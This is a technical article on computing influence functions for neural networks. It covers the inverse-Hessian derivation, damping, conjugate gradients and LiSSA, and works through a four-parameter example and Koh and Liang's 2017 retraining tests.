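# Inverting the Hessian for influence functions in neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent: conjugate gradients, damping and eigenvalue spread

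## Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

An influence function estimates how a trained model would have differed if one training example had counted slightly more or less. The technique comes from robust statistics, where Jaeckel, Hampel and Cook developed versions of it in the 1970s to find the data points that most affected a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. Researchers have since used it to look for mislabelled data, debug classifiers and trace the output of language models back to their training text. It is attractive because it needs only one trained model and its derivatives, whereas finding the exact effect of each of n examples takes n further training runs.

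Computing an influence estimate requires solving a linear system, because the estimate contains the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the model's parameters. In a neural network, this matrix is enormous. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using small random batches of data, also tends to stop at points where the Hessian is nearly singular or has negative eigenvalues, which makes its inverse unstable or misleading.

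### From a removed example to a linear system

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and J(θ) for the average of that loss over the n training examples. Suppose training has found parameters θ₀ that minimise J. Now take a weight ε away from example z and minimise again:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this gives back θ₀. At ε = 1/n the example has dropped out of the average, so θ(1/n) is the model trained without it. In between, the gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero at each minimum:

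∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term yields the Hessian H times the rate of change θ′(0), the second yields −∇L(z, θ₀), and what remains carries a factor ε and vanishes. So H θ′(0) = ∇L(z, θ₀). Following that rate of change in a straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters:

θ(1/n) − θ₀ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

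The chain rule then turns it into an estimated change in the loss on a test example t:

change in L(t) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

With this sign, a positive value means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helpful. Koh and Liang increase the weight of z instead of reducing it, which puts a minus sign in front. In their convention a positive score means that z was harmful, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Both conventions are in use, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one applies.

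Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the same derivation using the implicit function theorem, which makes its assumptions easy to identify. The gradient must be zero at ε = 0, so θ₀ must be a minimum. The derivation differentiates the gradient, so the loss must be twice differentiable, which fails at the kinks of hinge losses and of the ReLU units in most networks. H must also be positive definite, with all its eigenvalues positive. Otherwise the system may have no unique solution, or the path θ(ε) may follow a saddle point instead of a minimum. If the loss is strictly convex over the whole parameter space, there is only one minimum, so retraining from any starting point ends at θ(1/n).

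If SGD stopped early, a gradient g remains at θ₀ and the first assumption fails. Koh and Liang show that the formula still isolates the contribution of z to a single Newton step from θ₀, which is a jump to the stationary point of the local quadratic model of the loss. To first order, the jump is the sum of −H⁻¹g, which is the same whichever example is removed, and the influence term for z. Whether this term resembles the effect of retraining the network has to be tested by experiment.

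The linear approximation has some error even when every assumption holds. For example, fitting a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)² gives a minimum at the mean, 4, and a Hessian of 1. Deleting the 10 lowers the mean to 2, a change of −2, but the influence formula gives ¼ × (4 − 10) = −1.5. The estimate is too small because H still includes the deleted point's curvature. A Newton step that recomputes the Hessian without that point gives exactly −2, and such a step is exact for any quadratic loss.

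*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) studies how accurately the two methods estimate the effect of removing training examples from convex models. In these models, influence functions often capture the pattern of removal effects but significantly underestimate their size, especially when there are many parameters. For logistic regression on p Gaussian features and n training examples, the paper's results imply that the Newton step's error after removing one random example is of order p/n², ignoring log factors. The Newton step and the influence estimate differ by order p^(3/2)/n², which is larger by a factor of about √p. These results assume that p is well below √n, which is far from true of modern networks. The Newton step is still rarely used at scale because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal, while the influence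 function can reuse one.

### What the inverse does to each direction

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, …, q_p with eigenvalues h₁, …, h_p. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the training loss along its eigenvector. Let aᵢ be the component of the test gradient along qᵢ and bᵢ that of the training gradient. The test-loss formula becomes a plain sum:

change in L(t) ≈ (1/n) × (a₁b₁/h₁ + a₂b₂/h₂ + … + a_p b_p/h_p)

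The inverse Hessian divides each product of gradient components by the curvature in its direction. A direction with curvature 10 and a gradient product of 1 contributes 0.1 to the sum. Another with curvature 0.001 and a product of only 0.01 contributes 10, which is 99% of their total, even though the two gradients barely overlap in that direction.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Moving away from θ₀ along a steep direction sharply raises the loss on those points, so removing one example moves the parameters little. Along a flat direction that loss barely rises, and the parameters can move a long way.

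Dividing by the eigenvalues also makes the estimate fragile. Moving the second eigenvalue from 0.001 to −0.001, a tiny change beside the curvature of 10, flips its contribution from 10 to −10, and a helpful example then looks harmful. Where the curvature is negative, the quadratic model of the loss has a maximum along that direction, and the formula computes how that maximum would shift, which is irrelevant to where training would go. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the Hessian has no inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) state in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions, because their loss surfaces are often singular or negatively curved and training rarely runs to convergence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) goes further and treats non-invertible Hessians as a known property of neural networks in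 general.

Leaving the Hessian out and comparing gradients directly avoids the problem but loses information. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a study of which training examples make a language model give harmful replies, takes roughly this approach. It says that estimating the Hessian takes a great deal of computation, and it scores examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients. Koh and Liang showed what the inverse contributes by training a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computing the scores for one test image of a 7 with and without H⁻¹. Without it, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful. This had to happen because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative inner product. In fact, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

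### Solving the system without the matrix

With n examples and p parameters, forming the Hessian H takes on the order of np² operations, inverting it takes on the order of p³, and storing it takes memory proportional to p². Koh and Liang's logistic regression for all ten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries and fits in a computer's memory. A network with a million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take up four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would take around 10¹⁸ operations.

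The formula, however, never uses H⁻¹ on its own. It needs only the inverse applied to one gradient vector v, the inverse-Hessian-vector product, and this is the vector s that solves Hs = v. Iterative solvers can find s from a supply of products Hu for vectors u of their choosing. Such products are cheap, because Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along u. To compute one:

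1. Compute the gradient ∇J(θ), keeping the record of operations that automatic differentiation needs.
2. Take its dot product with the fixed vector u, which gives a single number that depends on θ.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to θ. The result is Hu.

For one training example, multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, a result that Koh and Liang credit to Pearlmutter (1994). With p parameters and n training examples, the product takes on the order of p operations for one example and np for the full training set, and the program stores no more than a few vectors of length p. A solver that uses k full products therefore takes on the order of knp operations, compared with np² + p³ for forming and inverting the Hessian directly. The speedup depends on k staying small, and k depends on the eigenvalue spread, the range of curvatures across directions.

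The order of multiplication also determines how many solves it takes to rank all n training examples by their effect on one test example t. Solving for H⁻¹∇L(z) separately for each training example z takes n solves. Since H is symmetric, the inverse can be applied to the test gradient instead. A single solve gives s = H⁻¹∇L(t), and the score of each training example is (1/n) times the dot product of s with that example's gradient. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that this suits normal use, in which there are far fewer queries than training examples. They also note that a search for the most influential examples still needs the gradient of every candidate, which amounts to a backward pass over the entire training set.

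### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual

The source of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues can be identified by splitting the Hessian into two terms. A network's parameters determine its outputs, and the outputs determine the loss, so applying the chain rule twice gives H = G + R, in the notation of *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025).

The first term, G, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It is the average of DᵀCD over the training set, where D is the matrix of first derivatives of an example's outputs with respect to the parameters, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to the outputs. G would equal the Hessian if the network were linear in its parameters. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs, so C has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does G.

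The second term, R, comes from the curvature of the network itself. It is the average, over examples, of the second derivatives of each output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error, this slope is the prediction error. R is therefore zero if the network fits every training example perfectly or is linear in its parameters. Otherwise, it can add positive or negative curvature.

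A network with two weights, a and b, shows all of this. Let the output be the product ab, the target 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the error is −0.75. Along the direction in which a and b grow together, G has curvature 0.5 and R has curvature −0.75, so the Hessian's eigenvalue is −0.25. If training continues to a = b = 1, the error and R are both zero, and the curvature in that direction is 2. The other direction, in which a grows as b shrinks, then has curvature zero because the product ab does not change to first order. The negative eigenvalue came from stopping early, but the zero eigenvalue comes from having more weights than the data can determine, so further training does not remove it.

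Hong and colleagues measured the size of R relative to H in small networks trained on 8×8 images of digits. This ratio fell sharply during training and then levelled off, and it was larger in deeper networks. Replacing H by G therefore changes the matrix substantially early in training but only mildly later.

Replacing H with G removes the negative eigenvalues but leaves those at or near zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. Bae and colleagues explain that this amounts to penalising the squared distance from the old parameters. Any positive λ makes G + λI invertible, but H + λI is positive definite only if λ is larger than the absolute value of H's most negative eigenvalue. Hong and colleagues, whose networks were small enough to compute every eigenvalue, instead inverted only those larger than 10⁻⁴ in absolute value and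 set the rest of the inverse to zero. This stops near-zero eigenvalues from producing huge values in the inverse, but when they applied it to H itself, negative eigenvalues beyond the cutoff remained and still reversed the sign of their contributions.

### How to tell whether an estimate is right

The obvious way to test an influence estimate is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again, and comparing the actual change in test loss with the predicted one. The new run can start from the initial random parameters (a cold start) or from the trained ones (a warm start). The choice makes no difference if the loss is strictly convex, but a neural network has many minima, so the two runs can end at different parameters. Bae and colleagues argue that the influence formula is more naturally connected to the warm start because it is a derivative taken at the trained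 parameters.

If the first run stopped early, much of the change measured after a warm start may come from the additional training rather than from the missing example. This is one reason Bae and colleagues propose a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which removes the example while keeping the model close to its current predictions and parameters. Removing one example among tens of thousands also has a small effect, and changing the random seed or the order of batches can easily have a larger one. Sindlinger and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason to doubt leave-one-out retraining as a target, even if it could be computed exactly.

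Most papers compare predicted changes with actual ones by reporting a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, and a few extreme points can dominate it. Spearman's is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only whether the order is right. The two can differ widely. For VGG13, a convolutional image classifier that Bae and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates against cold-start retraining had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a Spearman correlation of −0.07. Neither correlation reflects errors of scale. If every estimate were a tenth of the actual change, both correlations would be 1, which matters because influence functions have a known tendency to underestimate.

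The third common test removes many training examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), partly because ground truths such as leave-one-out effects take too much computation to obtain for large models. The LDS uses models trained on random, equal-sized subsets of the training data. For each test example, the attribution method predicts a model's output by adding up the scores of the training examples in that model's subset, with the sign set so that a higher score means a higher output. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over test examples.

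Later users of the score also average the actual outputs over several random seeds, which reduces the noise found in leave-one-out tests, but the score still requires training many models. Hong and colleagues trained 5,000 models for each setting, using 100 subsets and 50 seeds, on a dataset of 1,617 training images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the language model GPT-2 for a single experiment.

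Adding up scores is natural for influence functions because their first-order formula is linear in the example weights, but it assumes that examples do not interact. If the training set contains two near-duplicates, deleting either one may change almost nothing while deleting both changes a great deal. Scores that match the individual deletions cannot then add up to the joint effect. Both groups trained on random halves of the data, a much larger change than the infinitesimal one in the derivation. A high LDS is good evidence that a method correctly ranks the effects of large random groups, but weaker evidence about the effect of any single example.

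## Conjugate gradients, LiSSA and damping in a four-parameter example

The eigenvalues of H affect both how quickly an iterative solver for Hs = v converges and how stable the solution s is. An example with four parameters is large enough to show how.

Let the Hessian's eigenvalues be 100, 1, 0.01 and −0.005. The loss curves sharply in the first direction and is nearly flat in the third. In the fourth it curves slightly downwards, as it can when SGD stops short of a minimum. With the eigenvectors as coordinate axes, let the gradient v be (1, 1, 1, 1). Each component of s is then one divided by the corresponding eigenvalue.

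### What damping repairs and what it distorts

Damping changes each component from 1/h to 1/(h + λ), where h is the eigenvalue:

| λ | h = 100 | h = 1 | h = 0.01 | h = −0.005 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | −200 | −99 |
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.996 | 71.4 | −1,000 | −928 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 50 | 200 | 251 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

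Dividing the sum by n gives the influence score of a training example with gradient v on a test example with the same gradient.

Without damping, the fourth component is −200 and outweighs all the others. Damping of λ = 0.004 makes this worse, because it moves the eigenvalue from −0.005 to −0.001 and the component grows to −1,000. At λ = 0.005 the system has no solution. Above that value the component is positive, falling from 1,000 at λ = 0.006 to 200 at λ = 0.01. Neither −200 nor 200 is very reliable, since the first is the position of a quadratic's maximum and the second depends on how far λ is above 0.005. The answer becomes stable only when λ is many times larger than the size of the negative eigenvalue. Replacing −0.005 with exactly zero would change the component from 10.5 to 10 at λ = 0.1, but from 200 to 100 at λ = 0.01.

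A small fixed λ therefore does not guarantee positive definiteness. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026), which uses conjugate gradients to remove harmful contributions from jointly trained models, adds λ = 0.01 because neural network Hessians are often ill-conditioned or indefinite, and states that this ensures positive definiteness. That would be true of the four-parameter Hessian, but not if its last eigenvalue were −0.02. The method also shrinks any update longer than 1% of the length of the parameter vector. This limits the damage from a huge component, but because it scales every direction equally, a huge component with the wrong sign keeps that sign and still dominates the update.

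Damping also shrinks the solution in directions that were sound without it. Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, express this as a factor of h/(h + λ) on the undamped component. With λ = 0.1 the steep directions keep at least 90% of their values, while the third keeps only 9%. With λ = 1 the second direction also loses half. This can change which training example looks most influential. Against the same test gradient of ones, the example with gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 20.5 at λ = 0.1, and another with gradient (0, 10, 0, 0) scores 9.1. At λ = 1 the first example scores 2.5 and the second scores 5. As λ keeps growing, s approaches v/λ, and the ranking becomes the one that plain gradient products would give.

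The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the loss. Martens and Sutskever point out that doubling the loss requires doubling λ to get the same result, and published values differ by far more than a factor of two. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) adds λ to the curvature of the average loss, whereas the TRAK software adds it to the curvature of the summed loss. To get the same damping, λ must be multiplied by the dataset size in the second convention, so with 50,000 examples a λ of 0.01 becomes 500.

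Damped influence estimates also depend partly on how the parameters are scaled. Suppose a programmer stores one weight as ten times its value. Its gradient component falls to a tenth and its curvature to a hundredth, and these changes cancel in an undamped score. The damping stays the same, so it becomes a hundred times larger relative to that weight's curvature.

Using the Gauss-Newton matrix G instead of H prevents a sign reversal, which is why Zhu and Cangelosi recommend its damped form for models that SGD has not trained to convergence. The fourth eigenvalue of G might be 0, in which case the component would be 250 at λ = 0.004 and 100 at λ = 0.01. Its sign would be the same for every positive λ, but its size would still depend almost entirely on λ.

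### Conjugate gradients step by step

Write A for the damped matrix H + λI. If A is positive definite, solving As = v is the same as finding the minimum of the quadratic

q(s) = ½ sᵀAs − vᵀs

because the gradient of q is As − v, which is zero exactly at the solution. The residual r = v − As is the negative of this gradient, so it points in the direction in which q falls fastest. Plain gradient descent would follow r at every step. On a quadratic that is steep in one direction and flat in another, it then spends most of its steps undoing and redoing the same progress.

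The method of conjugate gradients chooses directions that do not interfere. Two directions p and p′ are conjugate if pᵀAp′ = 0, and in that case minimising q along one leaves it minimised along the other. The algorithm starts from s = 0, r = v and p = v and repeats four operations:

1. Multiply p by A. This is the only Hessian-vector product in the step.
2. Add a·p to s, where a = rᵀr / pᵀAp. This takes q to its lowest point along p.
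3. Subtract a·Ap from r to get the new residual.
4. Set the next direction to the new residual plus b times the old direction, where b is the new value of rᵀr divided by the old one.

The fourth operation makes the new direction conjugate to all the earlier ones, although the program stores only the most recent one. The table below shows the four-parameter example with λ = 0.01. Its last column gives the remaining error as a percentage of the starting error, measured in the norm that the method minimises, which is the square root of the difference between q and its minimum.

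| After step | h = 100 | h = 1 | h = 0.01 | h = −0.005 | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 2.92 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 50 | 200 | 0% |

Conjugate gradients finds the component along the steepest direction after two Hessian-vector products and nearly finds the next steepest after three. At that point it still gives a value of about 80 for both flat directions, whose damped curvatures are 0.02 and 0.005. The fourth product separates them. Stopping after three products would leave the two steep components almost exactly right, but the largest component would be wrong by a factor of more than two.

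### Negative curvature and sampled products

The minimum exists only because damping with λ = 0.01 made every eigenvalue positive. Without damping, q along the fourth axis is −0.0025x² − x. Its stationary point, at x = −200, is a maximum with value 100. At x = 1,000 the value is −3,500, and it falls without limit as x grows.

On the undamped matrix, the first three steps of conjugate gradients go downhill as usual and bring the last two components to 416 and 422. On the fourth step pᵀHp is negative, so the step length a is also negative, and the solver moves uphill to the stationary point, where they are 100 and −200. A program that stops when it detects negative curvature returns 422 for the last component, while a program without that test returns −200, the formal solution.

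A product with A involves every training example. With a large dataset, estimating the product from a fresh random batch at each step would take far less computation, but conjugacy is defined with respect to one particular matrix. If the matrix changes from step to step, the new direction is conjugate to the old one only under the latest batch's matrix, and the updated r is no longer the residual of any single system. Martens and Sutskever tried fresh batches and found that they worked poorly and that the solver diverged in some cases. Koh and Liang accordingly describe conjugate gradients as making a full pass through the n training points at each iteration, which is slow when n is large.

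Martens in 2010 and, independently, Byrd and colleagues in 2011 avoided the problem by using one batch for the whole run. The solver then converges, but to the solution for that batch's Hessian, which is least reliable in the flat directions. In the four-parameter example, suppose the batch's steepest eigenvector is tilted towards the fourth axis by a hundredth of a radian, about half a degree. The tilt adds 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, to the curvature along that axis, which is twice the original curvature. An optimiser can correct such an error in its next update, but an influence estimate comes from a single solve and has no later update.

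### The error bound and the number of steps

The standard guarantee for conjugate gradients depends only on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of A divided by the smallest. After k steps,

error after k steps ≤ 2 × ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ × initial error

with the error measured as in the table above. For large κ, the number of steps that guarantees an error of 1% is about ½√κ × ln 200, or 2.65√κ. With λ = 0.01 the damped eigenvalues run from 0.005 to 100.01, so κ is about 20,000 and the bound asks for 375 steps. With λ = 0.1, κ is about 1,050 and the bound gives 86 steps. With λ = 1 the figures are about 100 and 27. More damping makes the system easier to solve by making it a different system.

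The norm in this bound weights each squared error by curvature, so it gives little weight to errors in the flat directions, where the influence formula is most sensitive. Measuring error in Euclidean distance instead multiplies the right-hand side by √κ, and at λ = 0.01 the bound then guarantees 1% accuracy after about 725 steps instead of 375.

Both figures are far larger than the four steps that solved the example. The bound covers every matrix with the given κ, including those whose eigenvalues fill the whole range, while this matrix has only four eigenvalues. Martens and Sutskever explain the difference with polynomials. After k steps, the error along an eigenvector with damped eigenvalue z is its initial value multiplied by p(z), where p is a polynomial of degree k with p(0) = 1. Conjugate gradients finds the best such polynomial without computing it. If p has a root at an eigenvalue,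 the error there is zero, so in exact arithmetic the method finishes in no more steps than there are distinct eigenvalues.

A single root can also serve several eigenvalues that are close together. With λ = 1 the damped eigenvalues are 101, 2, 1.01 and 0.995. The last two differ by only 1.5%, so three roots nearly suffice, and the error after three steps is 0.3%. With λ = 0.01 the last two differ by a factor of four, and the error after three steps is 59%, as shown in the table. Damping therefore speeds up the solver in a second way, by bringing all the eigenvalues much smaller than λ in magnitude close to λ. For the solver, a network with a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones then becomes almost like a problem with the few large eigenvalues and one more.

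The polynomials also explain why conjugate gradients corrects the error in flat directions last. A root at 0.005 would remove the error in the flattest direction of the λ = 0.01 system, but it would multiply the error in the steepest direction by 1 − 100.01/0.005, or about −20,000. The method therefore needs another root near 100.01 before it can place one at 0.005.

In practice, rounding errors weaken the exact result. Martens and Sutskever warn that after only 5 to 10 iterations, even on a high-precision machine, the computed values can differ significantly from those of exact arithmetic. Even without rounding errors, a Hessian with a million distinct eigenvalues would need up to a million steps to reach the exact solution, so users of the method rely on clustered eigenvalues and on stopping early.

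A direct solver doesn't need a step count. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) writes the gradient of a deep network as a system of linear equations with a simple block structure, differentiates it, and rearranges the result so that one forward and one backward substitution solve (H + εI)x = b without forming the Hessian. The procedure resembles backpropagation through a modified network. Its damping constant ε has the same role as λ, so we still have to choose between −1,000 and 200 in the fourth component.

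### LiSSA

In *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016) proposed LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), a solver that works with Hessian estimates from sampled data. They designed it to train convex models such as logistic regression. Koh and Liang adopted the part that computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product, and in later papers on influence functions "LiSSA" usually refers to this part.

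It starts from the geometric series. For a number x between 0 and 2, 1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …, and the same identity holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. Since A can have much larger eigenvalues, a step size α first scales it down:

A⁻¹v = α × (v + (I − αA)v + (I − αA)²v + …)

A program can build up the sum one term at a time. Starting from u₀ = 0, it repeats

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − αAuₖ + αv

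and after J steps u contains the first J terms. At each step the program replaces A by the Hessian of a random batch plus λI, in Koh and Liang's version with a batch as small as one example. The batches are independent, so the average of u over many runs equals the result with the full matrix. To reduce the scatter, LiSSA repeats the run several times and averages the results.

Agarwal and colleagues noted that the recursion is also a form of gradient descent. Au − v is the gradient of the quadratic q, which conjugate gradients minimises, so each step is a gradient descent step on q. LiSSA is SGD on q, except that only the curvature term is random, because v is known exactly. It does not need conjugacy, so sampling does not break it in the way it breaks conjugate gradients.

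Each step multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue h by 1 − α(h + λ). Wang and colleagues require α to be below 1/(h_max + λ), where h_max is the largest eigenvalue, which keeps every factor between 0 and 1. In the four-parameter example, that limit is about 0.01. With α = 0.03, the factor in the steepest direction would be −2, so the error there would double and change sign at every step. When no bound on the curvature is available, Koh and Liang treat the scaling as a setting to tune until the series converges.

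The steepest direction sets α, and the flattest must then make do with it. With α = 1/(h_max + λ), the error in the flattest direction shrinks by only 1 − 1/κ per step, so reducing it to 1% takes about κ × ln 100, or 4.6κ, steps:

| λ | Condition number | Conjugate gradients, steps to 1% | LiSSA, steps to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 375 | 92,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,050 | 86 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 100 | 27 | 470 |

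A LiSSA step can require far less computation, however. With 50,000 training examples, 375 steps of conjugate gradients use almost 19 million single-example products. LiSSA's 92,000 steps use about 9 million with a batch of 100, and 92,000 with a batch of one. Leaving sampling noise aside, the two methods need the same number of products at a batch of 100 when κ is around 83,000. Above that, conjugate gradients needs fewer because its count grows with √κ rather than κ. Agarwal and colleagues found that LiSSA performed worse than accelerated first-order methods when κ was very large, and they cite later work that recovered the √κ scaling by running conjugate gradients on a subsample of the Hessian.

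Koh and Liang found LiSSA significantly faster than conjugate gradients. For logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, they averaged 10 runs of 5,000 single-example steps and predicted the results of retraining accurately. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than one full pass over the data requires. But that loss was convex, and its penalty on the size of the weights kept every eigenvalue well above zero, neither of which holds for a neural network.

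Sampling can also stop LiSSA from converging, even when α meets the condition above. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the Hessian of every single example, after scaling, has no eigenvalue above 1, a much stronger requirement than the same limit on the average Hessian. Take a model with one parameter, in which one example in a hundred has curvature 100 and the rest have none. The average curvature is 1, so α = 0.9 meets the condition. With a batch of one, most steps leave the error unchanged, but about one in a hundred multiplies it by −89. The average error shrinks to a tenth at every step, while the average squared error grows eighty-fold. With batches of 100, the average squared error shrinks by about a fifth at each step until it levels off at a floor set by sampling noise.

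Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, turn this into a condition on the batch size. They work with the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue can be zero, and show that the expected error shrinks at least as fast as (1 − λα)ᵗ over t steps. If the batch size is at least a small multiple of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, the squared error also converges, down to a noise level that falls as the batch grows. This result assumes a limit on how much the sampled matrices vary, which they checked on image and language models. The required batches are modest, so computation time depends mainly on the number of steps, which is of order 1/(αλ).

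For the original algorithm, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues requires much more computation, with a series of at least 2κ ln(4κ) terms and a number of repeated runs that grows with κ². For κ = 1,000, that means on the order of a million runs. In their experiments, a single run was often enough, and they did not explain the difference.

### Stopping early adds damping

Few users run LiSSA for 92,000 steps. The effect of stopping sooner follows from the sum of a finite geometric series. Write x for h + λ. After J steps, the component of u in that direction is

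α × (1 + (1 − αx) + … + (1 − αx)ᴶ⁻¹) = (1 − (1 − αx)ᴶ)/x

If x is much larger than 1/(αJ), the power is close to zero and the component is close to its correct value, 1/x. If x is much smaller, (1 − αx)ᴶ is roughly 1 − αxJ, so the component is about αJ regardless of x. The expression 1/(x + 1/(αJ)) has the same two limits, and between them the component exceeds it by at most about 30% when J is large. Stopping after J steps is therefore roughly equivalent to solving the system exactly with extra damping of 1/(αJ). Wang and colleagues derive this for influence functions, and *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) described the same effect earlier in problems where one optimisation is nested inside another.

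In the four-parameter example with α = 0.01 and no explicit damping, 5,000 steps give an implicit damping of 0.02:

| | h = 100 | h = 1 | h = 0.01 | h = −0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, λ = 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | −200 |
| LiSSA after 5,000 full-data steps, λ = 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 39.3 | 56.8 |
| Exact solution, λ = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The agreement is rough but good enough to be useful, and it extends to the negative eigenvalue. There, 1 − αh is 1.00005. Because this exceeds 1, the series diverges, but so slowly that the fourth component is still a plausible 57 after 5,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it would be about 29,000. A user who increased the number of steps to get a more accurate answer would see the estimate keep growing and never approach the formal solution of −200.

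Implicit damping also makes reported values of λ hard to compare. With λ = 0.01 and 5,000 steps at α = 0.01, the total damping is about 0.03, most of it implicit. Reducing the implicit part to a tenth of λ would take 100,000 steps. Preconditioning, which rescales the problem so that steep and flat directions converge at similar rates, reduces implicit damping in fewer steps.

Stopping conjugate gradients early tends to have a similar effect because it also handles steep directions first, but no single constant describes the result. The polynomial depends on v and on all the eigenvalues together, as in the example, where it gave both flat directions a value of 80.

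### How Hessian-free optimisation handled the same problem

Martens had met all of these difficulties in 2010 while trying to train deep networks. His method, Hessian-free optimisation, computes each training update by using conjugate gradients to minimise a local quadratic model of the loss. Each update therefore requires approximately solving the same kind of linear system that influence functions need. Koh and Liang cite his method as a source for their use of conjugate gradients.

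Hessian-free optimization, as Martens and Sutskever describe it, replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Martens found that this allowed much weaker damping and gave much better updates. The method keeps the batch fixed during each run of the solver and adjusts the damping strength λ during training by the Levenberg-Marquardt heuristic. After each update, the program divides the actual fall in the loss by the fall that the quadratic model predicted. If the ratio is above ¾, the model was reliable and the program multiplies λ by ⅔. If it is below ¼, the model predicted too large a fall and the program multiplies λ by 3/2.

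The solver stops when its recent progress on the quadratic becomes negligible, or after 250 steps. On one standard test problem, runs consistently reached this limit after the first hundred or so training updates. The limit saves time, but it also acts as damping. The later steps move mostly along flat directions, where the solution travels furthest from the current parameters and the quadratic model is least accurate. Martens therefore added backtracking, which measures the actual loss at several intermediate solutions and keeps the best of them. The best often came from well before the solver converged.

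Influence functions use a solver taken from optimisation, where a damping value can be tested against the loss and corrected within seconds, and a poor update does little harm. An influence estimate is a prediction about a model that nobody has trained, so testing a choice of λ or the number of steps requires retraining, which the method is meant to avoid.

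## Koh and Liang's 2017 test on a network that had not converged

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with the results of the retraining they are meant to replace, first on a convex model and then on a small neural network that had not reached a minimum. The convex model, a logistic regression for the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, served as a control. All the assumptions behind the formula hold for it, so a poor match would have pointed to the solver or the code.

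Koh and Liang trained this model with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the whole training set at every step and can get very close to the minimum. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on its loss, positive or negative. They removed each of these images separately, retrained the model, and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted one. The two matched closely when conjugate gradients were run to an exact solution, and other test images showed the same pattern. The average of 10 LiSSA runs was also accurate, and a single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

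### The network

The neural network had seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and used tanh, a smooth activation function. It had 2,616 parameters, a third as many as the logistic regression. Koh and Liang trained it on 10% of the MNIST training set for 500,000 iterations, with batches of 500 images. They used Adam, a relative of SGD that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They kept the network and the dataset small because they had to retrain many times.

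The network had not converged after 500,000 iterations. Another 500,000, each using the full training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Some of that drop may have come from removing minibatch noise, but the original parameters were clearly not at a minimum. The Hessian was also not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added damping of λ = 0.01 and solved the system with conjugate gradients.

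They then took the 100 training images with the largest predicted effects, removed them one at a time, and each time continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps. This took 3 million steps in total, six times the original training run. Retraining from random parameters for each image would have taken 50 million. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

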